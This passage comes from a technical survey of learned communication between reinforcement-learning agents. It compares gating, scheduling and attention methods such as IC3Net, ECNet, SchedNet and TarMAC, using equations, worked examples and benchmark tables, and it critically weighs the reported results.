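The pattern was different in the pushball task, where 50 agents share one reward for moving a ball 200 times their weight to a target. The normalised reward was 0.95 for ATOC, 0.86 for ATOC with messages off, 0.77 for BiCNet, 0.71 for CommNet and 0.50 without communication. ATOC thus kept about four fifths of its advantage over agents without communication when messages were off. Jiang and Lu suggest that communication makes training more stable and that agents learn to anticipate their partners through gradients from other agents. With messages on, different groups of agents pushed the ball, steered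 it and slowed it down near the target.

In a predator-prey task with 60 predators and 20 faster prey, ATOC predators scored higher against the other methods' prey than those methods' own predators did. The evidence for ATOC's prey is weaker. The other methods' predators scored low against them, but not much lower than in games between predators and prey trained by the same method.

### Testing the overload argument directly

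Removing messages while leaving the rest of the system unchanged is a better test of the overload argument. Mao, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Learning Agent Communication under Limited Bandwidth by Message Pruning* (2019), using a gate that also learns from the critic's estimates. They first train the agents with all messages, then label a message 1 if its gain exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold is either a moving average of recent gains or a chosen percentile, such as the 30th to remove 30% of messages.

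The agents in one task are routers that distribute traffic over a small network. The table shows how removing messages changed their reward.

| Messages removed | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| 12% | +8% |
| 24% | +14% |
| 28% | +5% |
| 67% | −9% |
| 79% | −14% |
| 100% | −59% |

Some messages did harm, many had little value, and a small share produced most of the benefit. This supports the overload argument more directly than the navigation results do, and it applies even to a small team.

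At a simulated junction with four cars, the gate cut messages to 24% and raised the reward from −37.6 to −14.6. The cars drove faster, which this reward strongly favours, but average collisions rose from 1.9 to 2.4, and from 7.2 to 11.3 with sixteen cars. A designer who cared more about safety might not consider the gate an improvement.

Mao and colleagues also tested a modified version of ATOC. It did well at the junction, where nearby cars matter most, but poorly in most of the routing tasks and in setting the power of Wi-Fi access points, where the nearest agents are not necessarily the most relevant. It also did not reliably reduce the number of messages, because an agent in several groups communicates in each of them. In the larger Wi-Fi task, ATOC sent almost four times as many messages as a system with no gate.

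### IC3Net: staying silent as an action

IC3Net, by Singh and colleagues, has a simpler gate. It is close to CommNet with an LSTM, but each agent also chooses at every step whether to share its hidden state. Leaving out the LSTM's separate memory cell, the equations are

$$g_j^{t+1} = f^g(h_j^t), \qquad h_j^{t+1} = \text{LSTM}\big(e(o_j^t) + c_j^t,\; h_j^t\big),$$

$$c_j^{t+1} = \frac{1}{J-1}\,C\sum_{j' \neq j} g_{j'}^{t+1}\, h_{j'}^{t+1}.$$

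Here $e$ encodes the observation, $C$ is a matrix of learned weights and $J$ is the number of active agents. The gate network $f^g$ outputs the probabilities of speaking ($g = 1$) and staying silent ($g = 0$), and the agent samples $g$ from them. The gate multiplies the hidden state before averaging, so a silent agent contributes a vector of zeros.

The gate removes irrelevant messages from the average. But IC3Net still divides the sum by $J-1$ however many agents are silent, so a warning from only one agent is diluted as much as in CommNet.

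Sampling a 0 or a 1 blocks backpropagation, so IC3Net trains the gate with REINFORCE, like any other action. Gradients from the receivers still train the message content.

IC3Net also differs from CommNet by training each agent on its own reward instead of the team's average. With an average, a car that drove perfectly is still penalized for a collision at the other end of the grid. Individual rewards reduce this credit assignment problem and also make it possible to train agents whose interests conflict.

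### How prey learn silence

To test whether the gate responds to incentives, Singh and colleagues used the version of predator-prey in which the prey can also use the channel and gains by staying hidden. The prey shares the predators' network weights. It learned to stay almost completely silent in all three variants: cooperative, mixed and competitive.

How often the predators communicated depended on the rewards. In the cooperative variant, they communicated nearly all the time. The prey also communicated at first and took longer to become silent, probably because the predators' experience pushed the shared weights towards communicating. In the mixed variant, the predators communicated some of the time. In the competitive variant, they rarely communicated, and did so mostly before reaching the prey.

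The prey needs this gate partly because of how IC3Net trains its messages. The gradient from a predator's reward flows back into the hidden states of every agent the predator listens to, including the prey, so training shapes the prey's messages to be useful to predators. Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the gate as a partial remedy for this design flaw. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn when to close the gate, but weaker evidence that it will learn to control what it reveals when the gate is open.

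### Individual rewards or the gate?

The table compares IC3Net with CommNet and with agents without a channel. The predator-prey task is the mixed variant on the largest grid, and the cars at the junction have no vision. In the StarCraft exploration tasks, ten medics have 60 steps to find an enemy medic on a square map. In the combat task, ten marines fight three zealots.

| Task | No messages, individual reward | No messages, average reward | CommNet | IC3Net |
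|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, steps (lower is better) | 75.0 ± 1.4 | 77.4 ± 0.8 | 76.5 ± 1.3 | 52.4 ± 3.4 |
| Traffic, medium, success | 3.4 ± 0.5% | 3.4 ± 0.5% | 54.3 ± 14.2% | 89.3 ± 2.5% |
| Traffic, hard, success | 35.0 ± 0.6% | 47.0 ± 2.9% | 50.2 ± 3.5% | 72.4 ± 9.6% |
| Exploration, 50×50, wins | 35.4 ± 1.7% | 18.0 ± 1.6% | 9.2 ± 3.1% | 64.2 ± 17.7% |
| Exploration, 75×75, wins | 9.0 ± 4.2% | 1.0 ± 0.2% | 2.1 ± 0.3% | 17.0 ± 15.2% |
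| Combat, wins | 74.6 ± 5.1% | 51.8 ± 3.0% | 88.0 ± 7.2% | 87.4 ± 1.0% |

Singh and colleagues fixed IC3Net's gate open at the traffic junction, because early tests suggested that this speeds up training in cooperative tasks. IC3Net's large lead there, with an improvement from 54.3% to 89.3% on the medium level, therefore comes from individual rewards and not from deciding when to communicate.

The same seems to be true of predator-prey. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues report that agents with individual rewards and the gate fixed open needed 50.2 ± 3.4 steps, slightly fewer than the 52.4 with a learned gate. The gate brought no benefit on this task, but they accept this small difference because the gated model also works in competitive settings, which seems reasonable.

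The two causes are harder to separate in the exploration tasks, because Singh and colleagues report no version with an open gate for them. Individual rewards probably explain part of the gain, since they also helped agents without messages. CommNet's agents tended to gather in one place and search together, which covers the map slowly. In combat, where staying together is an advantage, CommNet did as well as IC3Net.

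IC3Net's gate can also work with other ways of combining messages, and Das and colleagues later paired it with TarMAC.

### A gate without a price

IC3Net agents have no incentive to close their gates when needless messages do no harm. Vijay and colleagues showed this in a game where only one of five agents knows which of 20 actions earns a reward. The rewarded action stays the same for the whole 20-step episode, so one broadcast from that agent is enough. Without a gate, every agent sent 76 messages, counting each receiver separately. With an IC3Net-style gate, the informed agent still sent about 64 and each of the others about 46, although the others had nothing to report.

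ECNet subtracts a penalty for each message from the reward that trains the gate. In the best version, the agent with the secret sent 6.5 messages on average and the others sent none. The other agents' return fell slightly, from 18.1 with the IC3Net gate to 17.1.

A penalty can also worsen the bootstrapping problem and stop communication before it starts, because early messages carry no useful meaning and closing the gate immediately avoids the penalty. Vijay and colleagues therefore apply the penalty in only half of the training episodes and tell the agents which kind of episode they are in. The agents can learn a protocol in the episodes without a penalty and learn to use it sparingly in the others.

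The same researchers tested whether learned timing matters by comparing ECNet with gates that open at random (see table). In the task, each of two agents knows only the other's destination, which occasionally moves.

| Gate | Share of steps with a message | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Always open | 100% | 14.8 ± 1.4 |
| Random | 50% | 18.7 ± 0.3 |
| Random | 30% | 22.2 ± 0.9 |
| ECNet, lower penalty | 29% | 16.4 ± 0.4 |
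| Random | 15% | 29.4 ± 1.3 |
| ECNet, higher penalty | 16% | 17.9 ± 0.8 |

The learned gate clearly outperformed a random gate that sent about as many messages, and its advantage grew as messages became scarcer. Agents trained with the random gate still did fairly well at 50%, so halving the number of messages without much loss isn't enough to show that agents have learned when to communicate.

### SchedNet: competing for a turn

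A gate does not guarantee that the team stays within a fixed limit, because each agent decides separately. In a wireless network, agents that transmit at the same time can interfere with each other. *Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2019) therefore allows only $k$ of the $n$ agents to broadcast at each step. In its system, SchedNet, each agent computes a priority weight from its own observation, and a scheduler uses the weights to choose the speakers. The scheduler either picks the $k$ agents with the highest weights or samples $k$ agents with probabilities given by a softmax over the weights.

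*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) classes ATOC and IC3Net as individual control and SchedNet as global control, since a SchedNet agent's turn to communicate depends on all the agents' weights. Kim and colleagues point out that a central scheduler isn't strictly necessary at run time, because the method Wi-Fi devices use to share a frequency can approximate both selection rules.

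Choosing the highest weights is not differentiable, so training uses a critic with access to the global state. The critic estimates the value $Q(s, \mathbf{w})$ of a whole set of weights $\mathbf{w}$, and its gradient adjusts the networks that produce them. The message encoders and action networks train at the same time, because changing which agents speak also changes which messages the receivers must understand.

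Kim and colleagues tested SchedNet on a predator-prey task with four predators and a moving prey, in which one agent could broadcast per step. One predator saw a 5×5 block and the others only 3×3. With the highest-weight rule, SchedNet performed 43% better than the same system with agents taking turns. In a sample of 25 steps, the predator with the wider view spoke 14 times and the others three or four times each. Agents with no limit on messages still performed best.

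The random rule was hardly better than taking turns, probably because softmax converts modest differences in weight into nearly equal probabilities. The average weights in the sample were 0.74, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.26. If the random version learned similar weights, the best-placed predator would speak only about 35% of the time, compared with 25% when taking turns.

In a second task, two agents move along separate lines, and each observes only the other's situation. SchedNet with the highest-weight rule did 32% better than having the agents take turns, and it gave more turns to the agent whose partner had further to go. SchedNet fills every available turn, so it learns whose message matters most at a given moment but not whether any message is needed.

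### Speaking when beliefs differ

*Towards True Lossless Sparse Communication in Multi-Agent Systems (2022)* describes gating methods as high in variance and often unstable. Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, blames the noisy REINFORCE signal and replaces IC3Net's learned gate with a fixed rule. A small extra layer turns each agent's hidden state into a belief $b^i$, a set of probabilities over eight categories that have no preset meaning. Agent $i$ communicates with agent $j$ if

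$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(b^i_{t-1} \,\|\, b^j_{t-1}\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} b^i_{t-1}(k)\,\log\frac{b^i_{t-1}(k)}{b^j_{t-1}(k)} > \varepsilon.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two beliefs are identical and grows as they differ. Agents with the same beliefs should have little to tell each other, while a predator that has found the prey should have different beliefs from those still searching.

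On the 20×20 predator-prey grid, the best of four thresholds, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, averaged 73.8 ± 1.2 steps with a success rate of 42 ± 4%, compared with 75.3 ± 1.8 steps and 31 ± 9% for IC3Net. The difference in steps is small relative to the spread, and Kaman reports the best threshold from the same set of runs, which favours the new method. On the 10×10 grid, IC3Net had a higher success rate than the new method at every threshold.

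Both methods performed far below the level that Singh and colleagues reported. Kaman could not reproduce IC3Net's 52.4 steps and suggests that the original authors tuned settings they did not report. Kaman's agents also did worse without communication. On the 10×10 grid, they almost always ran out of time at 40 steps, while those of Singh and colleagues needed about 28. The comparison may therefore reflect poor training more than differences between the two gates.

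Under this rule, an agent can't compute the divergence without the other agent's latest belief, so one agent has to send eight numbers before the agents can decide to stay silent. Kaman says that all agents communicate at the first step because their beliefs start equal, but equal beliefs have zero divergence, so the formula keeps every gate closed.

The divergence also depends on direction, which is not always helpful. Suppose there are two categories, and one agent has the belief (0.9, 0.1) while another has (0.5, 0.5). The divergence from the confident agent to the uncertain one is 0.37, and in the other direction it is 0.51. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the uncertain agent would contact the confident one, but the confident agent would not contact the uncertain one.

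Kaman also reports a 12-point gain over IC3Net on a task where three agents must cover three landmarks, and attributes it to better internal representations, since the gate stayed open at every threshold. But the threshold has no effect on the agents if the gate never closes, and their average rewards still ranged from −237.5 to −218.3 across thresholds. That is a difference of 19 points, so the 12-point gain could be variation between training runs.

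## TarMAC: matching messages to receivers

A gate determines whether an agent communicates, but a message can be vital to one receiver and useless to another. Das and colleagues give the example of a search-and-rescue team, where news of smoke in the kitchen matters to the firefighter but hardly at all to the bomb-disposal robot. TarMAC handles this with separate vectors for sending and receiving, both learned from reward. Because the vectors are separate, TarMAC's weights, unlike VAIN's, need not be symmetric.

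### Signature, value and query

The message of agent $i$ at step $t$ has two parts, $m_i^t = [\,k_i^t,\; v_i^t\,]$. The signature $k_i^t$, a vector of 16 numbers, encodes what sort of receiver the message suits. The value $v_i^t$, usually 32 numbers, is the content. Every agent broadcasts both parts. Receiver $j$ computes a query $q_j$ from its own hidden state, compares it with each signature and takes a weighted sum of the values:

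$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp\big(q_j^{t+1}\cdot k_i^t/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \exp\big(q_j^{t+1}\cdot k_l^t/\sqrt{d}\big)}, \qquad c_j^{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_{ji}\, v_i^t,$$

where $d$ is the length of the signature.

Suppose signatures have four numbers, and a receiver's dot products with three messages are 4, 0 and −2. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives 2, 0 and −1, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If the messages' values are the single numbers 4, 7 and 1, the receiver's input is $0.844 \times 4 + 0.114 \times 7 + 0.042 \times 1 \approx 4.22$. A receiver with a different query would get a different mixture of the same three values. Without the division, the first weight would be 0.98. Dot products tend to grow as vectors gain more entries, and weights close to 0 or 1 leave almost no gradient for improving the match.

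Messages arrive one step late, so a car at the junction may already have moved a square by the time the others receive its message. The paper defines the query using the hidden state at step $t+1$, but that state already depends on the combined message, so the printed order can't be exactly right. Its equation for several rounds of communication pairs the incoming message with the hidden state from step $t$, and the query probably comes from that state too.

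The sum includes the receiver's own message, which VAIN leaves out. Das and colleagues found that this self-attention improved performance, especially when an agent had already reached its goal and only had to stay there. Such an agent no longer needed the others' messages, though its own was still useful to them.

Separate vectors for sending and receiving also allow one-sided attention. For example, two cars might have vectors that are single numbers. Both have a query of 2, but the car with priority has a signature of 2 and the car that must give way has a signature of 0. The car giving way computes a score of 4 for the other car's message and 0 for its own, so it gives the other car a weight of 0.98. The car with priority computes a score of 0 for the other car's message and 4 for its own, so it gives the other car a weight of only 0.02.

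The whole calculation is differentiable, so the receiver's error trains signatures, queries and values together. If $s_i$ is the scaled score of message $i$, then

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i\,(v_i - c).$$

In the three-message example, the second message has the value 7 and the combined input is 4.22, so increasing that message's match score would raise the input by about 0.32 per unit of score. If a higher input would reduce the receiver's error, training strengthens this match and weakens the other two. The gradient for a sender's value is proportional to that sender's weight, so the three senders get 84%, 11% and 4% of the receiver's gradient, whereas averaging gives them equal shares. The drawback is that a useful sender with a poor signature receives little gradient for improving its message.

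### One agent passes blue, another seeks it

The clearest illustration comes from SHAPES, a grid of coloured shapes originally designed to test visual question answering. Das and colleagues placed four agents in it. Each agent sees its own coordinates and the 5×5 patch around it, and has to reach a shape of a given colour. The reward at each step is the fraction of agents on their goals, so each agent benefits from helping the others.

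In the example they follow, agents 1 and 2 seek red, agent 3 seeks green and agent 4 seeks blue:

- At step 1, agent 4 happens to be on red. At step 2, agents 1 and 2 give most weight to its message, while agent 3, already on green, attends to itself.
- At step 6, agent 2 passes over blue, and agent 4 starts attending to agent 2.
- At step 8, agent 1 finds red, and agents 1 and 2 shift their attention to agent 1's messages.
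- By step 21, all four have reached their goals and mostly attend to themselves.

Das and colleagues suggest that agent 2's signature encoded the colour under it, agent 4's query encoded the colour it wanted, and the value contained the coordinates. Coordinates would be useless in the signature because agent 4 doesn't yet know where blue is. This reading fits the weights, though the researchers did not decode the vectors.

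Agent 2 needs no information about which agents, if any, are looking for blue. Its signature describes the message, and any agent with a matching query receives it. At a road junction, a signature could mean "for cars going from west to east" without naming a particular car. Matching messages this way lets the same network handle a changing team.

### Several rounds before acting

TarMAC agents can also exchange messages more than once between actions. After the first exchange, each agent updates its hidden state,

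$$h_j'^{\,t} = \tanh\big(W\,[\,c_j^{t+1},\, h_j^t\,]\big),$$

where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights. It then computes a new signature, value and query from $h_j'^{\,t}$, and the exchange repeats. The result of the last round becomes the agent's input at the next step.

A second round of communication can achieve things that a longer message can't. Suppose agent 1 wants to find blue. Agent 2 has seen that blue lies next to the triangle, but only agent 3 knows the triangle's coordinates. In the first round, agent 1 queries for "blue" and gets "next to the triangle". In the second, it can query for "triangle" and get the coordinates. A longer message from agent 2 could not supply them. Agent 3 could send them in the first round, but agent 1 would have no reason yet to give that message weight.

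Agents could also do this over two time steps, since their hidden states carry information forward. But each agent would have to act once before getting the answer, and at a junction that action may cause a collision.

### What attention adds

The table gives success rates from Das and colleagues, with standard errors over five training runs. In the House3D task, four agents search a simulated home for a fireplace using only a first-person camera view. They succeed if all four end within half a metre of it in 500 steps.

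| Task | No messages | Averaging | TarMAC | TarMAC, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES, 30×30, all seek red | 95.3 ± 2.8% | 99.7 ± 0.8% | 99.8 ± 0.9% | not given |
| SHAPES, 50×50, all seek red | 83.6 ± 3.3% | 89.5 ± 1.4% | 89.5 ± 1.7% | not given |
| SHAPES, 50×50, different goals | 69.1 ± 4.6% | 82.4 ± 2.1% | 85.8 ± 2.5% | not given |
| House3D, find the fireplace | 62.1 ± 5.3% | 64.3 ± 2.3% | 68.9 ± 1.1% | not given |
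| Traffic, easy | 84.9 ± 4.3% | 99.7 ± 0.1% | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 99.9 ± 0.1% |
| Traffic, hard | 74.1 ± 3.9% | 78.9 ± 3.4% | 84.6 ± 3.2% | 97.1 ± 1.6% |

When all the SHAPES agents seek red, attention adds nothing to averaging. This makes sense because a message is then equally relevant to every agent, so the sender can judge its relevance alone. An agent that sees no red can send something close to zero, and the average will mostly reflect messages from agents that do. Attention should help when relevance depends on the receiver, and when agents had different goals, it did 3.4 points better than averaging. But that is only about one standard error of the difference, and much less than the 13.3 points that agents gained from adding an averaging channel.

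The 4.6-point gain in House3D is a little more convincing, at nearly two standard errors, and agents using attention also needed fewer steps on average (82.5 against 101.3). Different goals can't explain the gain, because all four agents were looking for the same fireplace, but the relevance of each message may still have varied with the agents' positions.

The comparison with averaging at the hard junction is weaker than it looks. The CommNet figures of 99.7 ± 0.1% and 78.9 ± 3.4% equal 100% minus the failure rates that Sukhbaatar and colleagues published in 2016, so Das and colleagues seem to have taken them from the original paper. The hard-level figure comes from a version in which cars received messages only from nearby cars. That version's agents had a plain recurrent network with 50 hidden units and learned by REINFORCE, while TarMAC's had a GRU with 128 units and a joint critic. Any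 of these differences could explain the 5.7-point gap.

*Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced the learned weights with equal ones at the hard junction and kept the rest of the system the same. The success rate fell from 82.2 ± 6.0% to 72.0 ± 1.3%. But the learned weights were in the critic, which only guides training, and the cars exchanged no messages at run time. When the same attention module combined information from all the cars at run time, the success rate was only 22.8 ± 4.6%. Learned weights can evidently help with training, but these results don't show that they improve a communication channel.

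Das and colleagues also found that, on the hard level, cars gave most attention weight to cars between two junctions, where a collision may be imminent. The number of cars that received a weight above 0.1 rose with the number of cars present (rank correlation 0.49). They conclude that TarMAC adapts to the size of the team. Part of this correlation would arise without any learning, because if attention were split equally among up to nine cars, each would receive more than 0.1.

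### What the second round adds

The paper's strongest result is the increase from 84.6% to 97.1% at the hard junction, because both figures come from the same system with only the number of rounds changed. Das and colleagues saw no further gain from a third round.

TarMAC also tested values of different sizes. A single number worked almost as well as 64, and adding a second round of communication helped far more than lengthening the message. The paper's explanation is that one real number can be divided into enough ranges to cover everything the cars need to convey. However, the full message also included a 16-number signature, which affects what the receiver gets.

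A second round of communication also adds computation, because each agent passes its hidden state through another layer before acting. Das and colleagues report no control in which agents run this layer without exchanging new messages, so some of the gain may come from the deeper network.

Systems without attention also show this benefit. Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, trained several systems at the easy junction with one and two rounds. They also tried a single round with an extra training term that penalises messages spread evenly over many components. The table gives the highest success rate reached during training, averaged over three runs.

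| System | One round | Two rounds | One round, extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 74.8 ± 29.2% | 99.9 ± 0.0% | 91.6 ± 11.2% |
| TarMAC | 78.9 ± 0.3% | 99.5 ± 0.2% | 98.3 ± 1.9% |
| IC3Net | 87.4 ± 17.0% | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 99.8 ± 0.1% |

The second round helped CommNet's plain average at least as much as TarMAC's attention. This agrees with Shaik and colleagues' StarCraft II results, where averaging caught up with attention in two of three cases once agents had several rounds. Most of the benefit in that study also came early. When agents could reach only close neighbours, the win rate in the six-against-eight battle was 77.1 ± 7.6% with one round, 83.7 ± 10.0% with three and 83.8 ± 7.7% with six.

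The last column complicates this explanation, because TarMAC reached 98.3% there with only one round. The messages in a single exchange could therefore contain nearly all the information the cars needed. At the easy junction, a second round seems to make a good protocol easier to learn more than it makes a new kind of protocol possible. The one-round baseline is also suspiciously low, given that Das and colleagues reached 99.9% on a nearly identical level. Adding the second round doubled the number of messages TarMAC agents sent per training epoch, from 0.96 million to about 1.92 million.

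### Combining TarMAC with IC3Net

Attention alone is poorly suited to competitive tasks because every agent always sends a message. Das and colleagues therefore replaced the averaging in IC3Net with attention, and kept the gate and the rest of the training unchanged. The table gives the average number of steps predators needed in the mixed variant of predator-prey, over three runs.

| System | 3 agents, 5×5 | 5 agents, 10×10 | 10 agents, 20×20 |
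|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 9.1 ± 0.1 | 13.1 ± 0.01 | 76.5 ± 1.3 |
| IC3Net | 8.9 ± 0.02 | 13.0 ± 0.02 | 52.4 ± 3.4 |
| IC3Net with TarMAC | 8.31 ± 0.06 | 12.74 ± 0.08 | 41.67 ± 5.82 |
| IC3Net with TarMAC, two rounds | 7.24 ± 0.08 | not given | 35.57 ± 3.96 |

This is a better test of attention than the hard junction, since the two IC3Net systems differ only in how they combine messages. On the smallest grid, attention saved 0.6 steps and the second round another 1.1, both far more than the variation between runs. On the largest, attention saved about 11 steps and the second round about 6, but the runs varied so much that the 6-step saving could easily be due to chance. Singh and colleagues published the figures of 52.4 and 76.5, and Kaman later failed to reproduce the 52.4.

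In a similar task with ten predators and no gate, Vijay and colleagues found little difference between averaging and TarMAC, with success rates of 79 ± 7% and 81 ± 7%. How much attention helps in predator-prey therefore seems to depend on the rest of the system.

### How well the results carry over

Later papers have used TarMAC as a baseline, with very uneven results. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020) tested it at the junction with cars that could observe only their own square. TarMAC succeeded in 97.6% of episodes on the medium level and 89.2% on the hard one, compared with 78.1% and 40.5% for IC3Net. In *AC2C* (2023), TarMAC's success rate was similar on the medium level (93.8 ± 0.2%) but only 49.2 ± 1.1% on the hard one.

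Ding and colleagues attribute the difference from the original figures to heavier traffic and the lack of vision. But the arrival rate they list for the hard level is 0.03, lower than the original experiment's 0.05, so the lack of vision is the more likely cause. The two experiments use the name "hard traffic junction" for different settings.

TarMAC failed in another of Ding and colleagues' tasks, where seven agents had to spread out over seven landmarks. Its agents occupied 0.88 landmarks on average, compared with 4.25 for MADDPG, a method with a joint critic and no messages at run time. They tended to wander and avoid collisions instead of committing to a landmark, much as CommNet's agents did in the 50-agent version. The researchers suspect that TarMAC has trouble when a team reward can't be split into individual contributions. But they used TarMAC's default settings, so poor tuning may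 also explain the result.

### Targeting without saving or secrecy

In TarMAC, every message reaches every agent, and each receiver decides how much of it to use. Although the communication is called "targeted," the sender doesn't choose who receives its message. Ding and colleagues therefore call TarMAC "still a traditional broadcast approach."

TarMAC saves no bandwidth, because every agent receives every message. If each message has a 16-number signature and a 32-number value, each of twenty cars receives $19 \times 48 = 912$ numbers per round, even if it gives one message nearly all the weight. The signatures account for a third of this traffic. A second round doubles the traffic, and all of it has to arrive before the next action.

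Ding and colleagues reduced the communication load by adding a gate on the receiving side. During training, they used the critic to estimate how much incoming messages would change a car's action probabilities. A small network then learned to predict from the car's own observation whether the change would be large enough to matter, and the car requested messages only in that case. Communication fell by about 34% on the medium level and 37% on the hard one. The success rate did not fall on the medium level, and it rose from 89.2% to 92.2% on the hard one. Cars made most of their requests on the way into a junction and few after leaving it.

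Targeting doesn't keep information from rivals either, so an agent has to close its gate to withhold it. Das and colleagues point out that softmax weights never reach zero, so a little of each agent's state always leaks to everyone. A scaled score 10 points below the best one still gives a weight of up to about 0.00005. A rival can get more than these small weights suggest, because the receiver computes them. If it obtains the broadcast, it has the whole value and could learn a query that matches the signature, or ignore the weights altogether.

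### When nothing is relevant

Softmax weights also have to add up to 1, whatever the messages contain. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. In the example with scaled scores of 2, 0 and −1, subtracting 5 from each gives −3, −5 and −6. None of the messages now matches the query, but the weights are still 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 and the input is still 4.22, so the receiver can't tell whether the message with the highest weight is a good match.

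With self-attention, an agent that has no use for the others' messages can put the weight on its own. Senders can also make the values in irrelevant messages close to zero. But the agents have to learn to do both, and, as with averaging, a receiver still can't tell how many relevant messages it got.

When Vijay and colleagues combined TarMAC with gates, the version with softmax performed poorly or failed to train in some experiments. Their system replaces a missing message with zeros, which gives it a score of 0 and, before normalisation, a weight of $e^0 = 1$. Silent agents thus take weight away from those that speak. A message with a score of 2 gets a weight of $7.39/(7.39+4) \approx 0.65$ if four other messages are empty, but only 0.28 if nineteen are.

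Their alternative, TarMAC-Sigmoid, weights each message independently:

$$\alpha_{ji} = \sigma\big(w\,(q_j \cdot k_i) + b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $w$ and $b$ are two learned numbers. A missing message gets a weight of exactly zero. The weights no longer have to add up to 1, so they can all be small. With $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, scores of 2, 0 and −1 give weights of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.27 and an input of about 7.3. Scores of −3, −5 and −6 give an input of only 0.24, so the receiver can now tell the two cases apart.

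The table compares the three ways of combining messages in two tasks. In Secret, one of the five agents is informed, and the figures are the average return of the other four, out of a maximum of 20. In predator-prey, the figures are the share of episodes in which all ten predators ended up on the prey. The gates with a penalty are ECNet's, trained with either REINFORCE or the Gumbel-softmax.

| Task and gate | Averaging | TarMAC | TarMAC-Sigmoid |
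|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, no gate | 18.98 ± 0.12 | 18.35 ± 0.51 | 17.93 ± 0.71 |
| Secret, IC3Net gate | 18.13 ± 0.78 | 15.69 ± 4.16 | 18.08 ± 0.31 |
| Secret, penalty, REINFORCE | 15.50 ± 1.07 | 12.62 ± 1.40 | 17.12 ± 1.58 |
| Secret, penalty, Gumbel-softmax | 12.32 ± 2.90 | 4.58 ± 1.90 | 12.68 ± 2.57 |
| Predator-prey, no gate | 79 ± 7% | 81 ± 7% | 66 ± 36% |
| Predator-prey, low penalty, REINFORCE | 30 ± 16% | 66 ± 16% | 50 ± 26% |
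| Predator-prey, low penalty, Gumbel-softmax | 50 ± 8% | 83 ± 5% | 47 ± 27% |

The Secret results fit the idea that softmax attention works poorly when agents can stay silent. Without a gate, TarMAC did about as well as the alternatives, but with every kind of gate it did worst. Replacing the softmax with a sigmoid fixed this, although with the IC3Net and Gumbel-softmax gates, attention still did no better than a plain average.

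In predator-prey the order was reversed. The original TarMAC did best in all three rows, and with the Gumbel-softmax gate it kept its success rate while sending only 182 messages per episode instead of 711. This required another change, in which a receiver reuses the last message from an agent that is now silent. Without it, TarMAC with this gate did not train at all, which again suggests that empty messages are the problem. The sigmoid version's results varied enormously between runs, possibly because its weights can add up to anything from 0 to the size of the team, so the scale of the receiver's input keeps changing as agents find relevant information.

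## Fewer, shorter and less reliable messages

TarMAC's attention weights do not reduce traffic, because the agents still broadcast every message in full. In *Learning Multi-Agent Coordination through Connectivity-driven Communication*, Pesce and Montana (2020) use a neural network to compute a connection strength between 0 and 1 for each pair of agents from both agents' observations. A strength close to 0 means the pair has little to exchange, but both observations must already be in one place to compute it.

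Real links impose three separate costs. Each link an agent uses takes up capacity, longer messages take up more of it, and some messages arrive late, corrupted or not at all. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, combine the first two costs in one budget:

$$\sigma \times k \times d \le \beta,$$

where $\sigma$ is the fraction of the team that an agent sends to, $k$ is the number of communication rounds per time step and $d$ is the number of values in a message. An agent that sends 64 numbers to everyone once uses a budget of 64. So does an agent that sends 64 numbers to half the team in each of two rounds. The budget leaves out packet headers, rounding, delays and competition for the airwaves, so two systems with the same $\beta$ can still load a real network differently.

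### Cutting links

G2ANet, introduced in *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network* (2019), removes links altogether. *Master-slave Deep Architecture for Top-K Multi-armed Bandits with Non-linear Bandit Feedback* (2023) describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. The agents start as a fully connected graph, with a link between every pair.
2. A "hard attention" network chooses 1 (keep) or 0 (cut) for each link.
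3. A "soft attention" network gives each remaining link a weight.
4. Each agent acts on the information from its remaining links, and REINFORCE trains the policy.

G2ANet trains the second step with the Gumbel-softmax. Vijay and colleagues use the same method for gates in ECNet and give the formula:

$$y = \text{softmax}\big((x + g)/\tau\big).$$

Here $x$ holds the scores for keeping and cutting, $g$ holds one random number for each from the Gumbel distribution, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how close the result $y$ is to a clear choice. Suppose the scores are 1 for keeping and 0 for cutting, and the random numbers are −0.2 and 1.3. The sums are 0.8 and 1.3, so cutting is chosen. With $\tau = 1$, $y$ is (0.38, 0.62), and with $\tau = 0.1$ it is (0.007, 0.993). Over many draws, keeping is chosen 73% of the time, the same probability an ordinary softmax gives it. ECNet uses the straight-through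 version, which outputs 0 or 1 but uses the gradient of $y$.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems*, tested G2ANet on the easy traffic junction task with one communication round. G2ANet succeeded in 96.1% of episodes, compared with 87.7% for IC3Net, 79.4% for TarMAC and 71.5% for CommNet. The researchers did not report how many links G2ANet cut, so these results don't show whether it reduced communication.

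I2C, the main system of Ding and colleagues, chooses individual partners. Its training label comes from the critic, like the one for their TarMAC gate, but measures how much agent $j$'s action matters to agent $i$'s choice:

$$\mathcal{I}_i^j = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(a_i \mid a_{-i}, o)\,\|\,P(a_i \mid a_{-ij}, o)\big).$$

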